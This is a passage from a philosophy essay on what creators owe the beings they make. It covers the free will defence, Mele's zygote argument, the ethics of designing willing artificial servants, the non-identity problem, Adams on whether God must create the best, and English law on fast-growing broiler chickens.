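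Many philosophers think this answers Mackie's charge of contradiction, since a bare possibility is enough to rebut it. It is much harder to believe that none of the people God might have made would always have behaved well. Mackie later objected that an omnipotent God shouldn't be limited by facts about the choices of people who don't exist yet. Others, such as Robert Adams, doubt that there are any such facts. If there aren't, God had to take a chance, as parents do. Parents can't choose in advance a child who will never bully anyone, and we don't think they are wrong to have one who might.

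Plantinga's answer also requires that nothing determines a free choice in advance. If compatibilists are right that a determined choice can be free, God could have set up the world so that everyone would freely choose well, and Mackie's question still needs an answer.

Even if the defence succeeds, it covers only the harm that free creatures do. No creature chose the tadpoles' starvation or Charlie's leukaemia. Satta's Game Master could hardly excuse the tornadoes by saying that he respects the players' freedom. Plantinga suggested that free evil spirits might possibly cause suffering of this kind, but that doesn't give us a likely explanation of a child's leukaemia. Richard Swinburne argues that people need some natural dangers in order to learn how to help or hurt each other, and so face serious choices. Some diseases might serve this purpose, but it is difficult to see how the argument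 applies to animals that died in pain millions of years before there were people to learn from them.

### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) describes a creator who chooses a person for what he will go on to do, a case Fischer quotes in *The Zygote Argument remixed*. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the state of the universe and the laws of nature which zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into a person who would bring it about. She then assembles that zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary.

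The zygote becomes Ernie. Thirty years later he is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control. Nobody has coerced or brainwashed him. He thinks carefully, decides that a certain act is best and performs it, just as Diana planned. Mele argues as follows:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie isn't a free agent and isn't morally responsible for anything.
2. If determinism is true, ordinary zygotes come about in ways that don't differ from this in any respect that matters for freedom or responsibility.
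3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele himself is undecided about the first premise and therefore doesn't accept the conclusion.

Fischer, a compatibilist, starts with an ordinary couple and ends with Diana. Mary and her partner John use contraception properly, but it fails, and they have Ernie. It would be absurd to think that their precautions affect whether Ernie is responsible for what he does at thirty. It also wouldn't matter if they had been trying for a baby or had detailed hopes for it. Fischer then supposes that they have sex at a particular moment because they believe, correctly, that this will lead Ernie to perform the act. He thinks their reason is just as irrelevant, and that replacing the couple with Diana changes nothing.

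In another version, a fertility centre has too few zygotes, and a random-number generator decides whether a mindless robot will implant one in Mary. If Diana instead sneaks in and implants the same zygote herself, with plans for Ernie's future, Fischer can't see why Ernie would be any less responsible for what he does.

Someone who starts with Diana's case can make the same comparisons in reverse order and conclude that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible. Fischer calls this a stalemate. He argues that the zygote argument gives compatibilists no new reason to worry, since it shows at most that Ernie is in the same position as everybody else. This seems right, although it won't reassure anyone who finds Diana's case disturbing. Some compatibilists instead reject the argument's second premise, because they think Diana's plan for Ernie makes him different from other people.

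Philosophers also disagree about why Ernie would lack freedom, if he does. Mickelson, in *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015), points out that the reason might have nothing to do with determinism. Perhaps Ernie isn't free because he didn't make himself, in which case nobody is free, whatever the laws of nature are, since nobody has made himself. Huoranszki, by contrast, holds in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* that lacking control over one's own zygote undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions.

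Mele's case doesn't specify the act, so suppose Ernie poisons a colleague. If he isn't responsible, it is natural to blame Diana, since she planned the murder and used him to carry it out. But she is also to blame if he *is* responsible, just as someone who hires a killer is no less guilty because the killer acted freely. A created being's responsibility need not reduce its creator's, so Diana can't excuse herself by pointing out how carefully Ernie thought about the act.

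John and Mary are different, even in a deterministic universe. They had no idea that their son would poison anyone and didn't want him to, so they aren't to blame for the murder merely because they caused him to exist. A maker who could have foreseen the murder is somewhere in between, and we might call them reckless or negligent. None of this depends on whether Ernie has free will. His freedom matters mostly for how we may treat him. If he isn't responsible, it would be unfair to make him suffer for the murder, though we might still have to lock him up.

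### People who love the laundry

Diana made Ernie so that he would perform one act. A maker might also want a servant, designed to want to serve the maker or the maker's customers. Suppose a hotel commissions Ida, an artificial person with a mind as capable as a human's, who loves washing and folding sheets from the moment she exists. Her colleague Otto grew up above his parents' laundry, tried several other jobs and returned to laundry work. They are equally happy, and neither wants to do anything else.

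Petersen thinks making Ida is permissible. He agrees that slavery is wrong, but he takes slavery to mean forcing people to work against their will, and Ida works willingly. His defence covers only beings who want to serve from the start. He thinks it is wrong to change the desires of someone who already exists, so he wouldn't defend what OpenMind's engineers did to Emma.

Petersen compares such servants with retrievers. People bred these dogs to love fetching, partly for human benefit, but throwing one a stick is hardly cruel. If we could make a retriever as clever as a person, it might find better ways to fetch without enjoying fetching any less. We find laundry boring because of the tastes evolution happened to give us, and Petersen sees no reason why every intelligent being should share them.

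He also presents Kantians with a dilemma. If Ida can govern herself, we respect her by letting her do laundry, since that is what she wants. If she can't, we can no more wrong her than we can wrong a washing machine. The second claim leaves out suffering, even if strict Kantians have to accept it. If Ida couldn't govern herself but could suffer, she would be more like the baby with the pin in its nappy than like a washing machine.

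In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen answers the objection that the hotel uses Ida merely as a means. Customers use a shopkeeper as a means to their ends, but they don't wrong him, because they also respect his own ends. Ida too has an end of her own, which is clean sheets. Petersen accepts that the hotel must therefore let her go if she reasons herself out of her love of laundry, as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating. If the guests stop needing sheets while she still loves washing them, the hotel ought to dirty some for her. He also holds that the hotel may not own her. In the earlier paper, he compares paying for such a person to be made with paying an obstetrician.

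To test whether design takes away a person's autonomy, Petersen imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order. Natural selection might one day produce people who like nothing more than helping others, and the machine could make a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of them. Petersen finds it very hard to believe that the evolved person would be free and the copy wouldn't. By the same reasoning, Ida's contentment is as much her own as Otto's is his.

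Petersen is surely right that being designed doesn't make Ida's happiness any less pleasant. But comparing her with Otto only shows what the resulting people are like. Ida and Otto could be alike in every way that matters now, and somebody could still have wronged Ida. Similarly, two people can have identical scars, one from a fall and the other from an attack, and only the second has someone to blame.

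Petersen admits he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy" about making such servants. He gives this feeling little weight, because people have so often felt similarly about those who were merely unlike them. But he also warns against wishful thinking, since anyone who could make these servants would have a strong incentive to believe it was permissible.

### Self-respect and second thoughts

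Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with a case from Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A talking cow comes to the diners' table, recommends parts of its own body and looks forward to becoming steaks. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that the cow is as intelligent as the diners and can feel as much, and they think its makers did something terrible. The cow treats its life as less important than somebody else's dinner because its makers left it unable to see its own worth.

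They propose that any artificial being with a human-like claim to moral consideration should have an appropriate sense of its own value. This rules out a being who would kill itself to test the temperature of a can of soda, though they accept that a soldier may admirably die for his comrades. It also seems to rule out Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. His desires depend on his owner's in a way that isn't mutual. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves has to want the same.

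Upbringing makes no difference to this part of their objection. If Otto would throw himself under a van to save a guest's pillowcase, he lacks self-respect too, even if his parents raised him lovingly. If Ida loves laundry but wouldn't ruin her health for it, she may have as much self-respect as he does.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues from self-respect alone, without considering a being's history. His example is Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose makers designed her to want only the good of the girl she belongs to. Schwitzgebel contrasts servants like her with Cam, a man who has cleaned up in his university's cafeteria since graduating in the 1980s and never wanted a grander job. Cam takes orders, but he stays because the job suits him.

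Schwitzgebel's best argument for the importance of self-respect starts from the claim that it is good to recognise other people's worth. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror, respected all of them, and then noticed that one of them was you, it would be odd to decide that this passenger alone didn't deserve respect. He concedes that classical utilitarians will probably disagree with him about Klara, because a world of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure and very little suffering.

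Schwitzgebel and Garza's other proposal does distinguish Ida from Otto. They think a being that can reflect on its values should have a real opportunity, over time, to explore other values and perhaps change its own. They compare two space probes, both conscious and as intelligent as people. Sun Probe flies joyfully into the sun on a scientific mission as soon as it comes into existence. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other lives and finally chooses the same mission. By the time it chooses, it may be identical to Sun Probe apart from its memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that Second Probe chooses more autonomously and is more fully responsible for its choice.

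Otto is like Second Probe, but only because his parents let him try other things. If they had kept him in the laundry and told him nothing else was worth doing, his upbringing would have been as restrictive as Ida's design. So the proposal really distinguishes people who could have ended up with other values from people who couldn't, and the second group includes some people with human parents.

A maker with Diana's powers could satisfy the proposal and still get what she wanted. She could pick a zygote that would grow into someone who travels, reads, thinks hard about how to live and then decides to wash her sheets. He would have had every opportunity to choose something else. Schwitzgebel and Garza are compatibilists, so they can't object merely because the outcome was determined. They could say that the opportunity is valuable even if someone knows what he will choose, and that may be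 true, but many people would still feel that Diana had created a servant for herself.

No real maker has Diana's foresight. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that a being free to reject our values might be less useful to us and more dangerous, and they think it may be wise never to make one. They also note that people who explain evil by free will think God faced essentially the same choice when he made humans.

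### Does the design itself do wrong?

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, sets up the case so as to remove the usual objections. His servants are about as intelligent as people. They enjoy their work, never do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence, and they have no desires unrelated to serving. He argues that their makers would still impair their autonomy, by which he means their ability to govern themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

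1. How autonomous someone is depends partly on their relations with other people and on how they came to have their desires.
2. A willing servant's desires all depend on what someone else wants, and its maker gave it those desires because they were useful.
3. Someone with only such desires lacks self-respect, and to create someone that way is to disrespect their agency.
4. So making a willing servant impairs its autonomy.
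5. There is strong reason not to impair the autonomy of a being with a human-like mind.
6. So there is strong reason not to make willing servants, though other reasons could outweigh it.

To support the first premise, Bales uses another of Mele's cases. Ann is a hard-working graduate student, and Beth is an easy-going one until the dean hypnotises her into having Ann's attitudes. The two women now think alike, but Beth seems much less autonomous. This shows that history can matter, but the dean replaced values Beth already had, and Petersen agrees that it is wrong to overwrite someone's desires. Ida never had other desires, so Bales needs a different reason to think that her history is a problem.

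He offers two. One, which he also takes from Mele, is that her maker has compelled her to want what she wants, because she has no other desires that could lead her to give it up. The other, which he prefers, is that her maker has treated her as a tool. People who design someone's desires to suit their own show no respect for her as an agent, especially if they don't shape their lives around hers in return. The laws of physics also shape people's desires, but they can't disrespect anyone.

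To support the second and third premises, Bales uses Thomas Hill's 1973 example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites his friends and has sex when he wants to. Most of us think something is wrong with her position even if she is content with it. The servants in Bales's argument are more servile than the wife, because she probably still has some wishes of her own.

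How this applies to Ida depends on what she loves. If she washes sheets because the guests want clean ones, she is like the wife. If she loves clean sheets themselves, as Otto does, her desires don't depend on anybody else's, and only the objection to how she came by them remains. That objection doesn't apply to someone who got the same tastes from natural selection, or to Otto, provided his parents weren't raising him to be useful to them. Bales therefore has to say that Petersen's two molecular duplicates could differ in autonomy. This sounds strange if autonomy is something in a person's head, but less so if it depends partly on other people, as being married or employed does. Still, it seems clearer to say that Ida's maker has wronged her than to say that she has less control over her life than an evolved duplicate would have.

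Bales objects to only some kinds of design. He doubts that being designed by a god would impair his autonomy. He also suspects that a maker can choose a being's goals without harm if the maker has its flourishing in mind and leaves it plenty of freedom.

 

Pruss (2026) goes further, arguing that making an artificial person for any purpose of ours treats it as a mere means, even if our purpose is for it to live its own free life. This seems too strong, since it would also condemn the many good parents who have a child because they want it to live a free life. His better argument is that a designer controls a person's basic purposes, which ordinary parents don't. Chomanski (2019), in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*, also opposes making obedient servants. According to Schwitzgebel, Chomanski objects that the makers would be manipulative, which is a judgement of them as much as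 of what they do.

Bales doesn't think Petersen's example of retrievers undermines his own conclusion. He replies that a retriever has many desires that have nothing to do with people, and that it often wants to keep fetching long after its owner wants to stop. Respecting a dog's agency probably also takes less than respecting a person's. This reply shows that his conclusion is narrow, because someone who enjoyed helping people but also had friends, hobbies and opinions of her own wouldn't be a willing servant in his sense.

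The non-identity problem arises here too, since Ida wouldn't exist if the hotel had ordered someone more independent. Like Hurley and Weinberg, Bales answers that an act can wrong someone without leaving her worse off, as when a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. But the wife already had a preference, which her husband ignored. For a case of creation, Bales turns to Kavka's slave child and to Doran Smolkin's view that we can wrong someone by creating them without one of the central goods of a flourishing life. If autonomy is one of those goods, both the child and Ida have a complaint. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that a contented servant needs autonomy to flourish, and Bales himself worries that he may be reading human needs into a very different kind of mind.

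### Is being glad the same as consenting?

Ida can't have consented to her creation, even if she has thought about her life, approves of it, and says that none of this matters. Consent gives someone permission to do what would otherwise be wrong, so it has to come before the act, from a person who could have refused. Ida could neither consent nor refuse before the hotel made her. Similarly, a woman who wakes up with a nose job she never asked for hasn't consented to it, even if she is delighted with the result.

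If the surgeon had also given her a drug that made her love her new nose, her delight would count for even less. Ida's maker did something similar by designing both her life and her approval of it. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that the cow's offer of its own body amounts to consent, because the cow had no real chance to discover that it might want anything else. Otto's approval counts for more because he tried other jobs and might have preferred one of them. But it isn't consent to his birth, and his parents can't use it to justify having had him.

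Ida can still consent to things that haven't happened yet, such as tomorrow's shift. Whether she does depends on what would happen if she refused. If she could leave, knew her alternatives and could seriously consider them, her agreement would count about as much as Otto's. Bales's servants are free to leave, but nothing in them could ever make them want to, so their freedom probably doesn't give them much of a choice.

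Her approval is still good evidence that her life is pleasant, unless her makers designed her to say so whatever she felt. It is also a reason not to force her out of the laundry for her own good. Someone can consistently believe that the hotel should never have made her and that it should now let her fold sheets, and help her if she ever wants to stop.

She might also forgive her makers, or decide there is nothing to forgive. That is up to her, but the hotel can't rely on her forgiveness when deciding whether to order a second Ida. The baby with the pin in its nappy can't approve of its life or object to it, but the nurse can still know what she should do.

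## Is the being owed more if its creator could have made a better one?

The hotel that commissioned Ida could have ordered someone more independent instead of Ida, or it could have ordered Ida and given her shorter hours and a warmer room. We might say either choice would have been better, but only the second would have benefited Ida.

### The same child or another one

Suppose two women each have a son with the same chronic illness. It tires the boys and keeps them off school, but both enjoy their lives. On an invented scale like the farm couple's, each boy's welfare is 40, and a healthy child's would be 80. Hannah was already pregnant when her doctor offered her tablets that would have prevented the illness, and she didn't bother to take them. Lucy wasn't pregnant yet when her doctor warned her that any child she conceived in the next two months would have the illness, and she didn't bother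 to wait.

| Mother | The child she has | If she had taken more trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah | Joe, at 40 | Joe, at 80 |
| Lucy | Sam, at 40 | Kate, at 80, and no Sam |

Joe has a clear complaint, because his mother's laziness left him 40 worse off. Sam is in the same position as Marie's daughter, because if his mother had waited, she would have had Kate instead of him. He can't say that his mother left him 40 worse off, though he may have a complaint of the kind Hurley and Weinberg describe.

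This is easy to miss, because Lucy can truthfully say, "My child would have been healthier if I had waited." A headmaster can also truthfully say that his youngest pupils are taller than they were ten years ago, though he is comparing different children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the non-identity problem notes that some philosophers try to solve it by re-examining what it means to make "a person" worse off. Caspar Hare, for instance, has argued that we should care how "my child" fares, whoever that turns out to be. Hare's argument gives Lucy a good reason to wait, but it doesn't show that Sam has lost anything.

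Parfit thought the difference between the two mothers mattered less than it might seem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a government that can afford only one of two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women and treat those with a condition that would disable their child. The second would test women who hope to conceive and advise those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months. With either programme, a thousand healthy children would be born each year instead of a thousand disabled ones. Cancelling the first would leave a thousand children worse off than they would have been, while cancelling the second would leave no child worse off. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile. One can agree with him about the funding and still think that a minister who cancels the first programme owes the children more of an explanation than one who cancels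 the second.

Parfit's same-number principle fits this judgment. Under this principle, if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Hannah and Lucy each brought about an outcome that is worse by the same amount. But the principle only ranks outcomes. It implies that Lucy acted wrongly only if people must always choose the better outcome, and it doesn't imply that she owes Sam anything.

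The principle also doesn't cover choices between populations of different sizes. An obvious extension is the total theory, which ranks outcomes by everyone's total welfare. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this theory can rank an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one of people who live very well. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers reply that it isn't repugnant, or that nearly every credible theory of population has to accept some version of it.

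### Should parents choose the child with the best prospects?

Julian Savulescu's "Procreative Beneficence" (2001) goes further and argues that people who can choose among possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life, or a life at least as good as the others'. In his example, a couple have two embryos from in vitro fertilisation. Tests find nothing wrong with the first but show that the second has a predisposition to asthma. He thinks the couple should implant the first. He would also let parents choose on the basis of genes unrelated to disease, such as any that affect intelligence. He thinks other reasons can outweigh the reason to choose the child with the best expected life, and that we may try to persuade parents but not force them.

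Even if Savulescu is right, his principle gives the child no extra claim. If the couple implant the second embryo, their wheezing son could not have developed from the first. His parents may have ignored a good reason to choose the first embryo, but choosing it would not have helped him.

One objection is that parents don't have to be so impartial. Lillehammer, in *Reproduction, Partiality, and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a couple who know that any child of theirs will cost more than average to raise to a normal standard of living. They have one anyway, because they want a child of their own. Most of us would accept that explanation, and it would sound odd if they added that letting couples like them have children serves the general good in the long run. Lillehammer concludes that such partial concerns matter alongside impartial ones and don't need an impartial justification.

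The couple's wish explains why they had a child instead of helping somebody else's. It is a weaker reply to Savulescu, because the couple in his example have two embryos that are equally their own. Lillehammer concedes that it may make more sense for people to be impartial about children they might have than about children they already have.

Another of Lillehammer's examples fits Savulescu's case better. In it, the best outcome, judged impartially, would be for everyone to be as strong as possible. But a community of weaker people is flourishing, and its members would do badly in a society dominated by the very strong. They might reasonably want children like themselves, much as Wasserman's couple wanted a child like their own parents. To them, a generation of very strong children would be no improvement. Lillehammer doesn't think this kind of partiality excuses everything. Parents would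 not be permitted to create children with severe muscle weakness in order to watch them suffer, and people would rightly criticise a couple who ignored the burdens their plans placed on others. He also suggests that a government may have to be impartial where a couple need not be.

Critics who write about disability question the welfare numbers in the story of the two boys. The story stipulates that the illness halves their welfare, but real parents have to guess, and people without a disability often guess badly. When Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for a 1999 study, 54.3% of those with serious and persistent disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a way of being different that doesn't by itself make a person worse off, and that much of the disadvantage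 disabled people face comes from how others treat them.

If prejudice lowers a child's prospects, Savulescu's principle seems to give parents a reason to avoid having a child who will face it. Robert Sparrow has pointed out that in a racist society this would favour children with whichever skin colour attracts the least hostility. Savulescu can rightly answer that we should change the society instead, but a couple choosing between two embryos can't do that before their child starts school.

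These criticisms give us good reason to distrust confident rankings of possible lives. But some rankings may still be right, because some conditions cause pain or kill children young no matter how kindly other people behave.

David Boonin denies that Lucy did anything wrong. In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), he examines attempts to reject each premise of the argument used to clear Marie and finds them all unsatisfactory. He therefore accepts the conclusion he had called implausible, that choosing the worse-off child is not wrong if its life is worth living and nobody else suffers. Boonin thinks this conclusion seems less implausible once we see what it implies. It doesn't excuse Hannah, for example, and people who condemn Lucy may be thinking of someone like Hannah.

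The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that makes Boonin's position easier to accept. Your mother might have had a child with a different man whose genes would have given it a better life than yours, yet few of us think she did wrong by having you with your father. But she presumably loved your father, whereas Lucy only wanted to avoid a short delay. The same reasoning also implies that Parfit's community does no wrong when it uses up its resources and leaves later generations much poorer, which is harder to accept. One could take a position between Boonin's and Savulescu's and say that Lucy had a real reason to wait and acted badly by ignoring it without good cause, but did not wrong Sam.

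### Must God create the best?

An omnipotent creator could presumably have made somebody better than Sam or any of us. Plato and Leibniz thought that a perfectly good creator would make the best world he could. Robert Adams (1972), in *Must God Create the Best?*, argues that Jews and Christians needn't agree. He assumes for the sake of argument that there is a best possible world, and he sets utilitarianism aside because a utilitarian God would have to bring about the best outcome. There are then two ways to fault a God who makes a lesser world. He might wrong somebody or treat them unkindly, or his choice might reveal a flaw in his character.

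If God makes a lesser world, the inhabitants of the best one never exist, and Adams thinks we can't wrong beings who never exist. Only the creatures God does make could have a complaint. Adams then describes a world that meets three conditions:

1. None of its creatures would exist in the best possible world.
2. None has a life so miserable that it would be better for that creature never to have existed.
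3. Each is at least as happy on the whole as it would be in any other world in which it could exist.

Under the first condition, every creature is like Sam in that it would not exist in the better world. The second requires that their lives be worth living. The third rules out anyone like Joe, who could have had a better life. Adams concludes that God would wrong nobody by making such a world, because none of its inhabitants would have gained if he had made another.

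Adams also considers the possibility that only the best world meets the third condition. A creature might then complain that it would have been happier in some other world. If it is asking God to favour it at another creature's expense, Adams thinks the demand is unreasonable. It might instead say that God should never make a world containing a creature who would have been happier elsewhere. But a God who followed that rule could only have made the best world, and the creature wouldn't exist there. This reply works against such a general rule, but it doesn't answer a creature whom God could make happier in this world at nobody's expense, as Satta's Game Master could by stopping the tornadoes.

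Adams answers the charge of bad character by appealing to grace, which he defines as a disposition to love that doesn't depend on the merit of the one loved. A gracious God doesn't choose creatures because they are the best available, though he needn't prefer imperfect ones. Adams finds this idea in the prayers of believers, who thank God for their existence as an undeserved favour and don't normally praise his good judgement in choosing them.

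Critics answered Adams with a case about parents. A couple are so interested in children with severe intellectual disabilities that they want one of their own, but they can't adopt. So they take a drug that damages their reproductive cells and conceive a child with such a disability. They are rich and devoted, and the child is happy on the whole. Adams agrees that the couple have done wrong, but denies that they have wronged the child, because its life is worth living and any child without the disability would have been somebody else. He suspects people think the child was wronged because they confuse the case with injury during pregnancy, and because guilty parents naturally direct their guilt towards the child.

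Adams then has to say what the couple did wrong. He rejects the principle that it is wrong to knowingly create a less excellent being than one could have created, which would put God at fault too. He argues that a man who breeds goldfish does nothing wrong, though he could have bred dogs or pigs, which are more intelligent and capable of greater satisfactions. He also doesn't think parents must take a drug that would give them a child with superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness. He proposes instead that human beings should not knowingly and voluntarily have a child whose mental or physical capacities fall notably short of normal. His explanation is that God has purposes for human life, and parents owe it to God to respect them. God has no such duty to anyone, so he may still create lesser beings.

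This explanation won't persuade a non-believer, and disability critics would object to measuring children against a norm. Read literally, the rule also implies that Sri acted wrongly, though she could not have had a child without a disability and Adams's explanation mostly concerns people who deliberately cause a disability. His examples against the broader principle are more persuasive. Someone who sees nothing wrong with breeding goldfish doesn't really believe that we must always make the best being we can.

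Jerome Weinstock replied to Adams in 1975 that God would have been just as gracious if he had given undeserved life to superior beings. This seems right. Adams himself says that God could have graciously chosen the best creatures, so grace may permit God to make us but doesn't explain why he preferred us to them. Similarly, parents who love their son whatever he is like could have loved another child in the same way, so their love can't be why they chose him.

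Grover (2003), in *This world, ‘Adams worlds’, and the best of all possible worlds*, doubts that our world is an Adams world. The life of a baby who lives for a week in pain appears to fail both the second and third conditions, and Grover argues that we have little reason to think otherwise unless we can already explain why God allows such things. A world without life would also meet the conditions trivially, since it contains no creature that could fare badly.

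Grover also criticises Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder, who used Adams's idea to defend a creator who has no best world to choose. In their story, the omnipotent Jove ranks the acceptable worlds, uses a random device to pick one, and creates World 777. Juno does the same and gets World 999, but only by luck, so she is no better than Jove. Grover adds Freya, who is good but not omnipotent and makes the best world she can, World 1000. If the story makes sense, Grover says, it is a pity that God is omnipotent, because a weaker creator might have given us a better world. He thinks believers therefore need something like Leibniz's claim that this world is the best possible.

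Adams didn't claim to have explained all the evil in the world, so the first of these criticisms doesn't refute his narrower conclusion. He concluded that if a creature's life is good and could not have been better, it has no grievance merely because its creator could have made someone else.

### Fast-growing and slower-growing chickens

Farmers make this kind of choice on a large scale. Over a billion meat chickens go to slaughter in the UK every year, according to Cranston's (2023) High Court judgment in *The Humane League UK v Secretary of State*. Breeders have selected most of them for rapid growth. A fast-growing chicken reaches about 2.2 kilograms in five to six weeks indoors, and a slower-growing one takes seven to eight.

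In a 2008 study of leg disorders, Toby Knowles and colleagues assessed how well 51,000 broilers (chickens raised for meat) from 176 flocks could walk. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all, even though farms had already killed the lamest birds. The main risk factors were related to how fast the birds grew.

A bird might walk badly without being in pain, so T. C. Danbury and colleagues (2000) tested whether lame broilers would choose a painkiller. They offered 120 birds, half of them lame, two feeds, one containing the drug. The lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than the others did, and the more severe their lameness, the larger the proportion of drugged feed they chose. This is fairly good evidence that lameness is painful for broilers.

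Neither study shows what would happen if farmers changed only the breed. Annie Rayner and colleagues (2020) came closer by comparing commercial flocks in four conditions. Two slower-growing breeds lived at a planned maximum of 30 kilograms of bird per square metre. One of these breeds also lived at 34 kilograms, and a common fast-growing breed lived only at 34 kilograms. The fast-growing birds had the highest mortality, the most trouble walking and the most sores on their feet and hocks. They also played and scratched at the ground less, even than the slower-growing birds at the same density.

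The animal charity the RSPCA commissioned a trial by Laura Dixon, which had similar results. Cranston records that the RSPCA reported that the fast-growing breeds died more often, had poorer leg health and more muscle disease, and spent more time sitting and less time foraging, perching and dustbathing. The government criticised the RSPCA's methods and some of its conclusions. It accepts that fast-growing breeds can have a higher risk of some welfare problems, but says there is no consensus that keeping them inevitably harms them.

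Even if the studies are right, a farmer who orders slower-growing chicks next spring does nothing for the birds already in his shed. He also doesn't make the new chicks better off than they would have been, because otherwise they would never have hatched. "Our chickens would fare better" is therefore true only in the way that "my child would have been healthier" is true of Lucy. There would be less lameness, but no lame bird would have become sound. If the farmer instead gives his birds more space or a longer night, those same birds benefit, as Joe would have from the tablets.

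Chickens make a useful test of Savulescu's principle because the main objections to it hardly apply to them. Farmers don't want a fast-growing chicken in the way parents want a child of their own, and the birds' trouble walking isn't caused by prejudice. Most of us still think a farmer has a reason to choose the healthier breed, which supports the idea that the welfare of whoever will exist matters even when nobody is worse off. Boonin could reply that we object because we suspect these lives aren't worth living. That may be part of the reason. If the birds' lives are bad on balance, each has a complaint about its creation, whether or not a healthier breed exists.

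Adams's defence of God doesn't cover the farmer. Many of these birds could have been happier in a better shed, so they fail the third condition, and some probably fail the second. But his goldfish example does apply. Nobody criticises a chicken farmer for not breeding pigs, so our objection can't be that he failed to make the most excellent animal available.

This may not be a same-number choice. Both kinds of chicken reach the same weight, so if people eat as much chicken as before, farmers will need about as many birds. But in The Journal's *Fast-growing chickens are widely farmed in Ireland*, an Irish farmers' representative says that a conventional bird takes 38 to 42 days and a slower-growing one 56 or more. At 56 days instead of 42, a farmer could raise only three-quarters as many birds a year in the same shed. If chicken then costs more and people eat less of it, fewer birds will live.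 On the total theory, that could make the change bad, provided the lives of fast-growing birds are at least slightly worth living. Someone who finds the repugnant conclusion unacceptable for people will probably not be persuaded by this argument about chickens.

### What English law compares

English law has a rule that bears on this question, although it wasn't written to address the non-identity problem. Under paragraph 29 of Schedule 1 to the Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007, people may keep an animal for farming only if they can reasonably expect, based on its genes or physical characteristics, to do so without any harm to its health or welfare. The charity The Humane League UK argued that the government had misunderstood this rule and that its policy of allowing fast-growing breeds was unlawful. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023.

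In *Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024), three Court of Appeal judges unanimously dismissed the charity's appeal too. They said they couldn't resolve the scientific dispute, and by the end of the hearing the charity had stopped asking them to declare the policy unlawful. But they did explain what paragraph 29 means. A detriment counts even if it isn't obvious, though not if it is minor or brief, and higher productivity can't make up for it. The rule covers only problems that result from how people have bred the animal and that better conditions can't relieve. Lord Justice Males wrote that if a breed suffers from more heart disease, or from legs that can't carry its weight, better housing seemed unlikely to cure this, though he left the question to scientific evidence.

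The rule therefore separates harms that a farmer could relieve for the same bird from harms that he could avoid only by keeping a different one. For the second kind, the Court of Appeal said that the right comparison is with animals of the same species that people haven't bred in the same way. So a lame fast-growing chicken can suffer a legal detriment compared with a slower-growing chicken, even though it could never have been one. Philosophers who think a detriment must leave someone worse off than they would otherwise have been would reject this comparison. But the law only has to determine which animals farmers may keep, and that doesn't require showing that any bird is worse off for existing.

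The ruling did not ban any breed. In *Bred to suffer* (December 2026), Edie Bowles reported that The Humane League had asked five local authorities, which can prosecute farmers under the regulations, to investigate farms that keep fast-growing birds. She works for the law firm that submitted the complaints, so hers is a campaigner's account. She says some birds had serious problems even where shed conditions raised no significant concern. She doesn't report a prosecution. According to Plant Based News' *Public Money Is Being Used To Buy Frankenchickens*, ministers support a voluntary phase-out but are not considering a ban. The Journal reports that Denmark's animal welfare minister wants a national and EU-wide ban, and that the Norwegian meat industry has promised to stop using fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027.

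### What does a creator owe to the being it made?

Once Sam exists, Lucy could try to improve his life, compensate him, or look after him as any good mother would. Suppose a new treatment could raise either boy from 40 to 60 at a price an ordinary family could afford. Both mothers should pay for it. Lucy should pay because Sam is ill and she is his mother, and this reason would be just as strong if she could never have had Kate.

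Compensation is different, because it makes up for a loss. Hannah owes Joe compensation because she caused his illness, just as the father who ignored his daughter until she was six owed her more than ordinary care. Sam is 40 below Kate, but he didn't lose that 40, just as I haven't lost the talents my parents' other possible children would have had. Shiffrin might say that Lucy is responsible for the burdens of Sam's life, but on Shiffrin's view the parents of a healthy child are responsible for burdens too.

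Lucy must still do more for Sam than the mother of a healthy boy must do for her son, because ordinary care depends on what the child needs, and Sam needs more. Lucy also knew this when she conceived him, so she can hardly complain later that his care is more than she expected. The same is true of Sri and Aarav, even though Sri could not have had a healthier child. The extra duty comes from the child's needs and from what the mother foresaw, and being able to have a better-off child instead adds nothing to it.

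The same is true of the lame chickens. A farmer should treat them, give them more room, or kill them quickly if he can't relieve their pain. He should also order a different breed next time, but this won't help the birds he already has. Killing the flock to make way for healthier chicks would end its suffering, but it would harm the birds if their lives were still worth living.

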